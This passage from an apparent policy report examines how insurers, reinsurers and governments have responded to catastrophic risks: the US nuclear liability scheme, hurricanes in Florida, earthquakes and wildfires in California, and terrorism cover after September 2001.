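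The government charged operators for its indemnity, but the fee depended only on the plant's maximum power output (Trout, 2024), so an operator that ran its plant more safely paid no less. Trout's paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a version of this indemnity for AI developers in which the fee would depend on risk.

Because the Act provides separate cover, all ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. A family whose house is contaminated has to claim against the operator's cover instead of its own home insurance, so its protection depends on how much the operator's cover would pay.

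### How the operators replaced the government

When Congress extended the Act in the mid-1970s, it required reactor owners to provide a second layer of private money. If an accident at any plant costs more than the insurers' limit, every owner must pay a share of the excess. The law calls these payments retrospective premiums because the owners pay them after the loss. For large reactors, these premiums have effectively replaced the government's indemnity, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021), a law firm's summary of a study by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

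The table uses the July 2025 figures in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurers' pool | $500 million |
| Second | Owners of 95 reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything above | Congress decides whether to provide relief | No fixed sum |

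The first three layers total about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The regulator adjusts the second layer for inflation every five years. In October 2023 the maximum payment rose by almost 25%, according to Morgan Lewis' *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary-Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments* (2023). The layer also shrinks by $158 million for each reactor that leaves the scheme.

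The scheme is affordable because the owners only promise to find the $15 billion if they need it, and no fund has to hold it in advance. Keeping $15 billion of capital ready at 10% a year would cost an insurer $1.5 billion a year, or about $16 million for each reactor. By comparison, the average premium for the first layer at a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million.

The promise could fail if the owners all got into financial trouble at once. An accident large enough to trigger the payments might lead to shutdowns elsewhere, which would cut the income the owners need to pay. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981) noted in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* that the number of American reactors in operation fell considerably for a time after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The law limits what an owner must pay in any one year, which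 makes default less likely but means victims could wait years for some of the money.

### What two accidents did to cover and price

In March 1979, the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania suffered a partial meltdown that released relatively little radiation beyond the site. The insurers' pool had $140 million of liability cover. It advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the pool had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half its limit. No American nuclear accident has exceeded this first layer of cover.

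The damage to the reactor itself cost much more. Chernick and colleagues reported that property insurers had paid $213 million by early 1981 and expected to pay another $87 million within about a year, which would exhaust their $300 million limit.

The pool increased its cover after the accident, which counts against the claim that insurers tend to leave once a catastrophe looks likely. It raised its liability limit from $140 million to $160 million, according to the timeline of American Nuclear Insurers, as the pool is now called. Its property insurance arm raised its limit by 25% in late 1981 and proposed a further 20% for 1982.

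The most likely reason is that the loss was small for the companies that shared it. In 1980 one accident could have cost the pool at most $460 million, and foreign reinsurers carried half of that. The remaining $230 million came to about 4% of a year's profits and well under 1% of net worth for the large American insurers that Chernick and colleagues looked at. Most members' annual reports for 1979 barely mentioned Three Mile Island, and some discussed particular hurricanes in more detail. The survival constraint described earlier did not come into play, because these companies' policies had never covered enough of the loss from a nuclear accident to bring them close to insolvency.

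Property insurance, by contrast, is now sold by a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. After 1979 the NRC began to require owners to insure the cost of stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor, and the minimum is now $1.06 billion per site. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited is the only seller of this cover today. The commercial pool may have lost the business to a cheaper competitor rather than withdrawn, since another mutual of reactor owners already covered about 36 reactors in 1981.

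The 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan were a harder test, because three reactors released radiation at once and the government had to intervene financially. The Congressional Research Service (2018) put the expected damages to the public at $57 billion or more, and Morgan Lewis's summary of the NRC's 2021 study put the total cost above $200 billion. American insurers nonetheless raised their coverage limit from $375 million to $450 million in January 2017 and to $500 million in January 2024.

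Prices changed less than one might expect. The table shows the average premium for a site with one reactor, divided by the liability cover it bought. The 1981 figures come from Chernick and colleagues, and those for later years are official.

| Period | Cover per site | Average yearly premium | Premium as a share of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | $160 million | $380,000 | 0.24% |
| Mid-2000s | $300 million | $400,000 | 0.13% |
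| 2010–13 | $375 million | $830,000 | 0.22% |
| 2025 | $500 million | $1.1 million | 0.22% |

The price rose by about two-thirds between the mid-2000s and the early 2010s. Fukushima may have contributed, but even if it caused the whole increase, the rise was moderate and left the price no higher than it had been after Three Mile Island. The pool also relied less on foreign capacity, which supplied about half of its liability cover in the mid-2000s and about 13% by 2010–13. Trout takes the insurers' growing willingness to keep the risk themselves as a sign of confidence in their underwriting.

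Insurers have not taken on a larger part of the catastrophe. Adjusted for consumer prices, the pool's 1957 limit of $60 million would be well over $600 million today, so its real limit has fallen somewhat. The $16.3 billion now available from all layers is about 8% of the highest cost estimate for Fukushima. Congress guaranteed almost exactly the same share of the WASH-740 estimate in 1957. The comparison is rough because the Fukushima total probably includes costs that liability insurance would not cover.

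### Did insurers judge the risk better than engineers?

Trout's strongest evidence that insurers can price a catastrophe comes from this market. In 1975 the *Reactor Safety Study*, a government-sponsored analysis also known as the Rasmussen report, estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). In 1981 Chernick and colleagues, who were designing an insurance pool for the cost of dismantling reactors, calculated that insurers' premiums implied about one serious accident in 400 reactor-years. Trout writes that a 1992 review of actual events proved the insurers more accurate.

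The calculation reverses the usual premium formula. Leaving out some adjustments, it is:

**probability = premium × share left for claims ÷ average cost of a serious accident**

The average liability premium was $380,000. After a 30% deduction for expenses, $266,000 remained for claims, nearly all of it for large accidents. Chernick and colleagues assumed that such an accident would cost the pool between $73 million and $92.5 million on average, so the premiums would cover one about every 280 to 350 reactor-years. They then adjusted for interest on the premiums and for the refunds the pool pays after ten years if it has not needed the money, and did the same calculation for property insurance. The figure of 1 in 400 is their overall judgement, with extremes of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750.

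These premiums were for 1981, two years after Three Mile Island. By then American light-water reactors, the standard commercial type, had run for 517 reactor-years, and one accident had permanently shut down a reactor. An insurer without a model could have estimated roughly 1 in 400 by counting accidents, so the figure is weak evidence of foresight.

An older estimate is a fairer test. In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, made a similar calculation for a licensing hearing on the Three Mile Island plant and got 1 in 1,700 per reactor-year. At that rate, the chance of at least one serious accident in 517 reactor-years is about 26%, compared with under 3% at the Rasmussen rate. The accident therefore fits the estimate based on insurance prices better, though a single event can't show which is right. Chernick and colleagues also doubted Denenberg's method,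 which relied on the price of the last million dollars of cover. Owners had to buy the full amount, so that price may not have reflected anyone's view of the risk.

The engineers and the insurers were also estimating different things. The Rasmussen figure is for a melted core, while the insurers charged for any accident that wrecked a plant or brought large claims, including claims after an evacuation when little radiation escapes. Chernick and colleagues called the estimates very different but "not necessarily inconsistent". They calculated that a liability premium based on the Rasmussen figure would have been about $12,700 a year, a thirtieth of what owners paid. Some of that gap comes from accidents the engineers were not trying to count.

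Some of it may also be loading, the extra that insurers charge for taking on an uncertain risk. Chernick and colleagues assumed that this was little or nothing beyond what the 30% might contain. If the money left after expenses was instead 2.69 times the expected loss, as in the long-run pricing of catastrophe bonds mentioned earlier, the same premiums would imply one accident in about 1,100 reactor-years.

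*Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor 1992) does not settle the question either. In it, the NRC's staff estimated how likely past incidents, such as a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, had been to damage a reactor core. They did not compare the results with insurers' premiums or the Rasmussen report. They found several dangerous incidents in the 1970s and far fewer in the 1980s. From 1984 to 1990, the probabilities for all American reactors added up to no more than about 0.022 a year. With roughly 100 reactors running, that is at most one core-damage accident in about 4,500 reactor-years, which is closer to the Rasmussen figure than to the insurers'.

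Taylor warned that these numbers are very uncertain, and they leave out earthquakes, floods and high winds. Still, the review supports the insurers' estimate for the 1970s and the engineers' for the later 1980s. The longer record also counts against 1 in 400 as a lasting estimate. At that rate, American reactors should have had about ten more accidents like Three Mile Island in the roughly 4,000 reactor-years they have run since 1981, but they have had none. The premium per dollar of cover is nonetheless almost the same as in 1981. Even allowing for refunds, much of it probably pays for the insurers' capital and uncertainty, so premiums are a poor guide to what insurers believe about the probability of an accident.

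### Is the cap a subsidy?

Opponents of the Act argue that it subsidises nuclear power by reducing its insurance costs and protecting it from the financial consequences of the worst accidents. Reitze and Rowe (1987), writing in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, called the public's protection "only the illusion of coverage". They proposed that the utilities build up their own compensation fund if insurers would not provide enough cover.

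Supporters reply that the public has paid almost nothing. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, described the cover as "paid by the commercial sector at no cost to the public or the government" in a briefing quoted in World Nuclear News' *US nuclear liability premiums adjusted*. The NRC also judged the public cost negligible in its 2021 study. These statements fairly describe government spending so far, but they leave out the risk the public carries without being paid for it. If the second layer runs out, Congress has committed only to considering whether more relief is needed.

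The value of that free protection depends on a probability that nobody can observe. A $200 billion accident would exceed the $16.3 billion available by about $184 billion. If the chance of such an accident is one in 100,000 per reactor-year, the expected uninsured loss is $1.8 million a year for each reactor, more than the average premium for the first layer. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is $184,000. A private insurer would charge far more than either sum, because it would also need a return on the capital it held to cover the loss.

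Removing the cap would not necessarily get victims more money. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that a company's liability is limited in practice by what it owns. A high cap combined with compulsory insurance can therefore pay victims more than unlimited liability for a utility that goes bankrupt. This is a good defence of the Act for reactors that would exist anyway, but a weaker one for reactors built only because of the cap, since without it their neighbours would have faced no nuclear risk.

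Supporters can also point to the inspections that came with insurance. The pool's engineers visit each site and can add a surcharge to the site's premium. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which operators inspect one another's plants and share good practice. When one utility's managers ignored the institute's warnings, it took them to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Taylor considered the institute's inspections a significant factor in plant safety, but could not separate their effect from that of new regulations and the utilities' own efforts.

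The cap is harder to credit with any of this. The retrospective payments give operators a reason to watch each other, since the owner of ten reactors could owe about $1.6 billion for another company's accident. But operators would also have that reason under a higher cap, and a stronger one if their payments rose with it. The mutual that requires the inspections insures its members' own plants and income, which the cap on liability to the public does not protect.

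## Hurricanes, earthquakes and wildfires in Florida and California

Unlike the nuclear pool, which had limited its share of the loss before the first accident, home insurers in Florida and California had already covered homes across whole cities, at premiums based on past claims. A hurricane in 1992, an earthquake in 1994 and a series of wildfires that began in 2017 made that coverage look much more expensive to provide. Both states also control what home insurers may charge, so it isn't obvious whether insurers left because of the risk or because regulators would not let them charge enough to cover it.

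### Hurricane Andrew and the first catastrophe models

Hurricane Andrew struck Florida south of Miami on 24 August 1992. It led to 790,000 claims and caused $26 billion of damage, $15.5 billion of it insured, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2007), which made it the costliest catastrophe in US history up to then. Eleven insurers failed, leaving unpaid nearly 25,000 claims worth $500 million. Florida's guaranty fund, which pays the customers of failed insurers, ran short, so the state allowed cities and counties to issue $500 million of bonds to fund it.

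The size of the loss surprised insurers partly because, before Andrew, they set prices by estimating future losses from past ones, adjusted for recent trends (Claims Journal, 2012). That works well for burglaries, which happen every year. But a hurricane with a 1% yearly chance of hitting a given city has a 74% chance of not appearing in a thirty-year record, in which case an actuary who relies on that record will charge nothing for it.

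A catastrophe model can estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened. *The market for catastrophe risk* describes how AIR, one of the first modelling firms, combined the science of storms and earthquakes with the engineering of buildings. AIR simulated many storms, each with its own path and wind speeds, and calculated the damage to the homes and cars that one insurer covered. The calculation included the rise in building prices when a whole region needs repairs at once. AIR then counted how often the simulated loss exceeded a given amount to estimate the yearly probability of a loss that large. Few insurers used such models before Hurricane Andrew, but they became a standard tool afterwards.

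*The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance* (Froot and O'Connell, 1999) used a simpler simulation of this kind, fitted to disasters between 1949 and 1994, to estimate the expected loss on individual reinsurance contracts. The estimates suggest that in the 1970s and early 1980s reinsurers sometimes sold cover for less than its expected loss, so they could expect to lose money on it. Home insurers relied on similarly short records and may well have underpriced their policies too.

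Insurers' earlier estimates had been much too low, but the new models were still far from precise. USAA, which insures military families and lost $620 million in Andrew, bought cover in 1997 for losses between $1 billion and $1.5 billion. AIR put the expected loss at 0.63% of the cover per year. By 1999 its estimate for the renewed contract was nearly a third lower, at 0.44%, mainly because it had revised the model, even though USAA's exposure had grown by about 5%.

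### Florida keeps its insurers from leaving

Insurers asked for large rate increases after the storm, and when state regulators reduced these, some began to withdraw. State Farm and Allstate, two of Florida's largest home insurers, said hurricanes were uninsurable, according to PropertyCasualty360's *A National Cat Fund* (2007), and the industry unsuccessfully lobbied the federal government for a national catastrophe fund.

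Florida temporarily banned insurers from dropping customers, extended the ban, and limited the share of policies each insurer could decline to renew. Tom Gallagher, the state's insurance commissioner at the time, recalled in PropertyCasualty360's *Former Florida Insurance Commissioner Recalls Hurricane Andrew's Game-Changing Impact* (2012) that insurers disliked the rules but were not going to challenge them in the circumstances. The restrictions kept many households insured, so the number of policies understates how many insurers wanted to leave. They probably also discouraged new insurers, which would have risked more by entering a market they might not be able to leave.

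The state also expanded an insurer of last resort, the forerunner of today's Citizens Property Insurance, to cover homeowners nobody else would. It grew so quickly that officials began to doubt whether it could pay its claims. In 1993, when private reinsurance was scarce, they added the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, which reinsures the state's home insurers. The Insurer's *Hurricane Andrew 30 years on* notes that the fund's designers based its structure on the results of catastrophe models.

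During the run of quiet hurricane seasons that followed, the fund built up money, and new, mostly local insurers took over many of the policies from the insurer of last resort. Several severe hurricanes then hit Florida in 2004 and 2005. Poe Financial, the state's fourth-largest home insurer, collapsed in 2006 and left 316,000 policyholders needing new cover. Citizens had 18% of the market by the end of 2007 and 23% by the end of 2011, according to FORC, a legal group that follows insurance regulation.

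Since Hurricane Andrew, most national insurers have avoided selling home insurance in Florida, limited how much they sell, or put their Florida business into a separate subsidiary, according to Milliman's *The Florida property insurance market ran aground*. A bad enough hurricane can bankrupt the subsidiary without bankrupting the parent. Insurers based in Florida, which had 6% of the market when Andrew struck, replaced the national companies. They have little business elsewhere to offset hurricane losses, so they depend heavily on reinsurance, including the state fund's. Their main rating agency requires them to have enough reinsurance for a one-in-130-year hurricane, a lower standard than Europe's one in 200.

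So Florida homeowners could still buy cover thirty years later, but from different sellers and with permanent public support. That counts as withdrawal by the test set out at the start. A shortage of capital cannot easily explain it, because the large national insurers had long since recovered from Hurricane Andrew.

### What happened to reinsurance

Reinsurers negotiate prices with insurers without a regulator's approval, so the reinsurance market shows how sellers respond to the same hurricanes when their prices aren't regulated.

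Many reinsurers initially pulled out. In the year after Hurricane Andrew, 38 foreign and eight American reinsurers left the business or stopped covering catastrophes, according to *The Future of Global Reinsurance* (1996). The average American insurer had previously had about $144 million of catastrophe reinsurance. According to *Property Cat Woes Have Financial Solutions* (1997), that had fallen to $93.7 million by January 1993, and insurers could not buy enough at any price. Insurers wanted more reinsurance because the storm had shown them how much they could lose, and Kent, in *This time the Sunshine State's issues are man-made*, describes demand spiking as capacity fell.

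The premium per dollar of cover rose by about two-thirds, from 12.4 cents in 1989 to 20.7 cents in 1994. The premium rose much more relative to the expected loss. Froot and O'Connell found that by 1993 the ratio of the two was between five and seven times its historical average. The two measures differ partly because insurers had to bear more of each loss before reinsurance began to pay. Suppose a contract cost 12.4 cents per dollar of cover and had an expected loss of 5 cents, so that the premium was about 2.5 times the expected loss. If a higher deductible then halves the expected loss to 2.5 cents while the premium rises to 20.7 cents, the premium becomes more than eight times the expected loss.

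Froot and O'Connell then asked whether lost capital or a new view of the risk had caused the price increase. If reinsurers had learned that hurricanes were worse than they thought, they should have raised prices mainly for insurers with many customers in hurricane country. If they were short of capital, they should have raised prices for everyone, since the same capital backs all their contracts. Froot and O'Connell studied the contracts that Guy Carpenter, the largest broker in this market, arranged between 1970 and 1994. In the year after Andrew, prices rose sharply even for insurers with no business in the Southeast, and the contracts least exposed to hurricanes had the largest increases. Across the whole period, a disaster costing $10 billion raised average prices by 19% to 40% in the following year, and insurers bought 5% to 16% less reinsurance. In the estimate that put the average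 increase at 19%, an insurer with all its business in the affected region paid only about 4% more than one with none there.

This is good evidence for the lost-capital explanation, but Froot and O'Connell assume that people learn from a hurricane mostly about hurricanes. The modelling firms also covered earthquakes and other perils, and an insurer that had just discovered how badly past claims predicted hurricanes had reason to doubt its other estimates. That doubt could explain part of the general rise in prices. Later events still favour the lost-capital explanation, because prices fell and quantities grew somewhat after 1994, even though the models stayed in use and the Northridge earthquake gave insurers another large loss.

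New money arrived quickly. Mid Ocean Re opened in Bermuda in November 1992, about three months after the storm, and Kent counts nine more new reinsurers in the following months. Reinsurers mostly repriced. The shortage was severe, but it began to ease within about two years without a public rescue of the reinsurers themselves.

*The market for catastrophe risk* found that insurers typically bought little protection against the very largest disasters, although those are the ones most likely to ruin them. Until 1997, USAA had reinsurance only for losses up to $1 billion. That year it covered the next layer of losses with a catastrophe bond. Investors asked for 9.1 times the expected loss and offered to buy about three times as many bonds as were for sale, which suggests the price was higher than it needed to be. The study attributes much of the high price to scarce capital and the market power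 of established reinsurers.

### Northridge and the duty to offer earthquake cover

In January 1994 an earthquake struck the Northridge district of Los Angeles. *The California Earthquake Authority*, an article in Structure magazine, puts the damage to insured homes at about $10 billion, more than insurers had collected in earthquake premiums over the previous thirty years. Insurers therefore could not cover the damage from those premiums alone. This does not by itself prove that the premiums were too low, because a disaster expected once a century should cost more than thirty years of premiums.

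Since 1984, California had required every company selling home insurance to offer earthquake cover as well, so an insurer that wanted to stop taking on earthquake risk had to stop selling home insurance. By January 1995, companies with 93% of the market had restricted or ended their sales of home policies, according to the California Earthquake Authority, and the housing market suffered too. Ordinary cover for fire and theft became hard to buy, even though neither had become more likely.

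The clearest evidence on insurers' motives comes from the California State Automobile Association, which had no losses from the Northridge earthquake. It was the state's fourth-largest home insurer, with 257,000 policyholders, all in Northern California. The Los Angeles Times' *Northern California Auto Club Will End Homeowners Coverage* reports that it stopped writing new home and earthquake policies, citing its growing exposure in some of the state's riskiest areas. Claims had not drained its capital, so the more likely cause is that Northridge changed its view of what an earthquake near San Francisco would cost. Its rivals' retreat may also have contributed, because the customers they turned away had fewer places to go, and each one the association accepted would have increased its accumulation risk.

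Insurers also blamed the law for leaving them with high-risk customers. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurers well-braced for next big California earthquake* (2006), they said that homeowners near faults accepted the cover and those in safer places declined it. An insurer can look up a home's distance from a fault as easily as the owner can, so this differs from the usual adverse selection, in which buyers know more about their risk than the insurer does. If mainly high-risk owners bought cover, it was most likely because prices didn't vary enough from street to street, which better maps or freer pricing could have fixed.

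Many owners turned to the FAIR Plan, California's insurer of last resort. According to AIR Worldwide, the plan took on 236,000 property owners and $13.5 billion of cover in less than two and a half years, for only $40 million in premiums. Of that cover, $10 billion was in Los Angeles County. An earthquake that destroyed a tenth of the insured property would have used up more than thirty years of premiums. The plan could bill the state's insurers for a shortfall, so its growth gave the companies still in the market another reason to cut back. The insurance commissioner closed it to new home and earthquake policies in June 1996.

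Lawmakers still required insurers to offer earthquake cover but made the requirement cheaper to meet. In 1995 they allowed a basic policy that covered the house itself and left out extras such as swimming pools and patios. In 1996 they created the California Earthquake Authority, a publicly managed, privately funded body. A home insurer that joined could satisfy the law by selling the Authority's policies, and the Authority would bear most of the risk. It opened that December with member companies that held 71% of the market.

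The Authority still needed someone to share its losses. It planned a catastrophe bond, but National Indemnity, a reinsurer owned by Berkshire Hathaway, offered a lower price just before the deal was due to be signed. *The market for catastrophe risk* puts the premium at $113 million a year for $1.05 billion of cover over four years, or 6.3 times the expected loss. Berkshire's market value rose by almost $300 million after the announcement, so its shareholders apparently thought the price favored Berkshire. In 2006 the Authority estimated that it could pay up to $7.5 billion in claims, and the law allowed it to reduce everyone's payments if the damage came to more.

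Insurers were thus willing to sell home insurance again almost three years after Northridge, once they no longer had to keep the earthquake risk. They did not take that risk back. Officials had thought of the Authority as temporary, but it still has a little over 60% of all home earthquake policies in the state, according to *New California insurance commissioner has a bold plan for state-run wildfire insurance* (Ding, 2026).

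Most California homeowners do not buy earthquake insurance. The take-up rate was just over 10% in 2019, although the state has about two-thirds of the country's earthquake risk. Any homeowner whose insurer belongs to the California Earthquake Authority can buy its cover, so nobody has refused them. Some may underestimate the danger or expect public help after a disaster, and others may judge that a basic policy is worth less than it costs. The Authority pays several times the expected loss for reinsurance and has to recover the money from its customers, which makes that last judgement more likely.

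### California's wildfires

California regulates wildfire insurance prices under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988 and which requires the elected insurance commissioner to approve rate increases. Until the state changed its rules at the end of 2024, insurers could not use catastrophe models to set wildfire rates or charge policyholders for the cost of reinsurance. They had to rely on past losses, much as Florida's insurers had before Hurricane Andrew.

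When a risk is growing, a rule like this keeps the premium below the expected loss. Suppose insurers must base premiums on average losses over the past twenty years, and yearly fire losses suddenly double and stay there. After five years the average has risen by only a quarter, so the premium covers about 63% of the expected loss. Insurers also can't charge customers for reinsurance, which usually costs several times the expected loss, so they must either pay for it out of their own profits or keep a risk that might bankrupt them.

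After a series of destructive fires, State Farm and Allstate stopped writing new home policies in California, and other companies declined to renew policies in places that looked likely to burn. Many of their former customers went to the California FAIR Plan. The table shows the total value of the property it covered. The 2021 and 2024 figures are calculated from growth rates in the plan's *Key Statistics & Data*, and the later ones come from the plan, E&E News' *Californians continue their struggle to find property insurance* and the broadcaster KQED.

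| Date | Property covered by the FAIR Plan |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | About $167 billion |
| September 2024 | About $458 billion |
| September 2025 | $696 billion |
| March 2026 | $750 billion |
| June 2026 | $768 billion |

A Stanford University study cited by KQED found that the plan's share of California homes rose from under 2% in 2020 to 5%. It covers about half of homes in some of the most exposed places, including Malibu and Truckee. Home insurance premiums statewide rose by 84% over the same period, so regulators had slowed price increases but not stopped them.

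Two wildfires in the Los Angeles area burned down almost 17,000 structures in January 2025. Insurance Journal's *Even Low-Risk Homes Are Caught Up in California's Climate Insurance Crisis* (2026) puts the cost at $40 billion. The head of a survivors' group told Ding that many members had been with private insurers for decades and were moved to the FAIR Plan months before the fires. Their old insurers had collected premiums in the years without a fire but owed nothing when one came, because annual policies did not insure the owners against being dropped.

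The new rules had been in place only a few weeks when the fires started. Under the state's Sustainable Insurance Strategy, insurers may use catastrophe models and include reinsurance costs in their rates, and in return they commit to writing more policies in areas at risk of wildfire. By August 2026, eleven groups of home insurers had made such commitments, according to the California Department of Insurance's *FAIR Plan growth slows below 2%* (2026).

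The FAIR Plan grew by 35,000 to 50,000 policies a quarter in 2024 and part of 2025, but by about 16,000 in the first quarter of 2026 and 12,305 in the second. Insurance Journal's *California FAIR Plan Residential Enrollment Declines* (2026) reports that the plan's home policies fell by 4,951 in October, the first monthly decline on record. About 17,500 policies left the plan that month and 12,500 joined.

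One month is limited evidence. The plan also raised its rates by an average of 29.1% in October, so some customers may have left because of the price, perhaps without finding another insurer. *Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies* (Sumagaysay, 2026) describes a CalMatters analysis that found companies were writing few new policies in high-risk areas despite the incentives.

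### Price controls or the risk itself?

Insurers have long blamed Proposition 103 for their departure from California. If they are right, the wildfire case mainly shows how companies respond when they are not allowed to charge enough to cover their costs, rather than how insurers respond to tail risks.

Experience since 2024 largely supports them. The Los Angeles fires were expensive and made the danger look greater, so if lost capital or a changed view of the risk explained the withdrawals, insurers should have retreated further. Instead, they began to return once they could charge more. The department has an interest in crediting its own reforms. Insurers also had to promise to expand in exchange for the new rules, so their return was not entirely voluntary, though they were free to refuse the exchange.

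The places where cover disappeared also suggest that price controls played a part. A Bloomberg analysis reported by Insurance Journal found that 14% of FAIR Plan policies, and 28% of the value the plan covers, are now in largely urban areas with low fire risk. Wildfire alone gives insurers little reason to give up such homes, but they do have a reason if rates for the whole state are too low, because every policy then adds to the loss. Some companies were also willing to sell outside the price rules. Surplus lines insurers can cover Californians without having their rates approved, and *California's homeowners insurance market is now 15% nonstandard* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that placing a home with one of them, or with the FAIR Plan, has become routine.

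Price controls explain less about the most dangerous areas, where insurers remain reluctant to sell coverage under the new rules. They also can't explain why reinsurers left after Hurricane Andrew, because no regulator set reinsurers' prices. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, insurers reduced their coastal business from Texas to Cape Cod, under many different state regulators. In 2023, American home insurers as a whole paid $1.10 in claims and expenses for every dollar of premium, so California was not the only state where prices had fallen behind costs.

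Comparing many states should help to separate the two causes. In *The Catastrophic Effects of Natural Disasters on Insurance Markets*, Viscusi and Born (2006) used state-by-state records of every American home insurer from 1984 to 2004 to study what followed the period's twenty costliest natural disasters, including Andrew and Northridge. Insurers raised their rates, so two years later claims took a smaller share of premiums. Total premiums still fell, so people were buying considerably less cover. In the year after a disaster, the number of companies selling home insurance in an affected state dropped by an average of 11, out of roughly 130 to 190. Raising rates was therefore a more common response than withdrawing, though some insurers did withdraw.

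In states where insurers needed approval before changing their rates, fewer companies sold home insurance, and a company was more likely to leave in any given year. After a very large disaster, however, the states with the strictest rules lost fewer insurers. The number of companies fell by 22 over two years where rates were freer, but by only 3 where regulation was strict. Viscusi and Born suggest that companies feared losing their other business in the state, such as car insurance, if they stopped covering homes. Florida's limits on non-renewal would have had a similar effect.

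Their measure of regulation is also crude. It records only whether a state required prior approval, so a state whose commissioner approves every request counts the same as one whose commissioner rejects most of them. A later study by Born and the economist Barbara Klimaszewski-Blettner found that strict regulation increased insurers' losses from unexpected catastrophes, according to the summary in the Independent Institute's *Hurricane Season Sure to Devastate, Property Insurance Doesn't Have To* (2009). The institute favours free markets, but the finding is plausible, since a company that can neither raise its price nor leave has to keep covering homes it would rather drop.

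The evidence suggests that price controls were a major cause of insurers' retreat from ordinary Californian homes after 2017, and a smaller cause of their retreats in Florida and after the Northridge earthquake. After Northridge, the duty to sell earthquake cover probably did more to drive insurers away than any limit on its price. Insurers left Florida both because regulators refused to approve full rate increases and because they discovered that one storm could bankrupt a company with too many customers in its path. Higher rates help with the second problem only if they cover the capital or reinsurance that such a storm would require.

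In November 2026 California voters elected a new insurance commissioner, Jane Kim, who plans to review the state's 2024 insurance rules and wants a public programme to take over wildfire cover for all existing homes. Membership would be compulsory, so safer homes could not opt out, and the programme would not have to earn a profit. The plan needs the support of lawmakers and the governor (Jergler, 2026, *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms*).

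A state-sponsored study published in April 2026 estimated that a public wildfire insurer would need about $25 billion of starting capital, or $6 billion if it also spent $2 billion to $3 billion a year on reinsurance. Californians now pay roughly $3 billion to $6 billion a year for the wildfire part of their home insurance, so reinsurance alone would take at least a third of that money, and possibly all of it. Starting with $25 billion would be less expensive than it looks, because the state can borrow more cheaply than a private company can raise capital. But even an insurer that has no shareholders and sets its own prices would have to raise the $25 billion or pay reinsurers to commit most of it.

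## Terrorism after 11 September 2001

Until September 2001, American insurers covered businesses against terrorism without charging for it, whereas insurers in Florida and California had charged something for hurricanes and wildfires, though too little. Their commercial policies treated a bomb like any other cause of fire or explosion, and in most of them the terrorism cover was silent. GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2001), testimony by the audit office of Congress, describes the cover as a normal feature of insurance contracts at the time.

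Insurers had a warning in February 1993, when a truck bomb under the World Trade Center in New York killed six people and cost the industry about half a billion dollars. They paid the claims and kept covering terrorism at no charge.

British insurers had faced the same problem after the Irish Republican Army bombed the Baltic Exchange in the City of London in April 1992. Reinsurers then announced they would stop covering terrorism against commercial property in Britain, and insurers prepared to exclude it because they did not want to hold the risk alone. In 1993 the industry and the government set up Pool Re, a mutual that reinsures its members against terrorism. The members pay it premiums, and the Treasury promised to make up any shortfall.

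Expectations of another attack probably explain why British insurers retreated and American insurers carried on. The IRA had been bombing English cities for two decades and would obviously try again, while Americans could treat the 1993 World Trade Center attack as a freak event. The size of the loss does not explain the difference, because both bombs cost insurers hundreds of millions.

### The retreat

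The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers about $32.5 billion at the time. The US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office puts this at $59 billion in 2024 prices in its *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), and says reinsurers paid about two-thirds. Webel (2025), in *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, calculates that the loss was about four times the insured property losses from the rest of the 20 largest terrorist attacks combined.

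Reinsurers began to exclude terrorism as their contracts came up for renewal, many on 1 January 2002. They could do this without permission, but the insurers who depended on them needed state regulators to approve a new exclusion. By early 2002, 45 states had done so. Workers' compensation, which pays employees injured at work, was an exception because state laws do not let insurers exclude terrorism from it. After the attacks, more employers had to get this cover through the states' assigned markets, which allocate customers that no insurer has chosen to take.

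Aviation insurers moved fastest. They could cancel war and terrorism liability cover at seven days' notice, and within a week of the attacks they gave that notice to airlines around the world. They then offered to restore the cover at a higher price, but with a limit of $50 million for injury and damage on the ground. Airlines could not operate on those terms, so governments, including those of the United States and Britain, provided temporary cover.

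Airports had the same trouble. Knorr (2001), in *Prepared Statement of Walter K. Knorr*, told a Senate committee that Chicago's insurer had cancelled the war and terrorism liability cover for the city's two airports, O'Hare and Midway, and then quoted new terms. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first two.

| | Before the attacks | Quoted in October 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | $750 million | $150 million |
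| Yearly premium | $125,000 | $6.95 million |
| Price per $1,000 of cover | $0.17 | $46.33 |
| Yearly chance of a full loss that the premium would just pay for | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 22 |

The price of each dollar of cover rose 278-fold. Probably no one at the insurer believed there was a 1-in-22 chance of a $150 million claim, and the premium formula does not imply that anyone did. If the insurer set aside $60 million of capital for the policy and wanted a 10% return, $6 million of the premium went to that return. The remaining $950,000 would cover a full loss about once in 160 years. The old premium is harder to justify, because for $750 million of cover it would have provided a 10% return on just $1.25 million of capital, with nothing left for claims.

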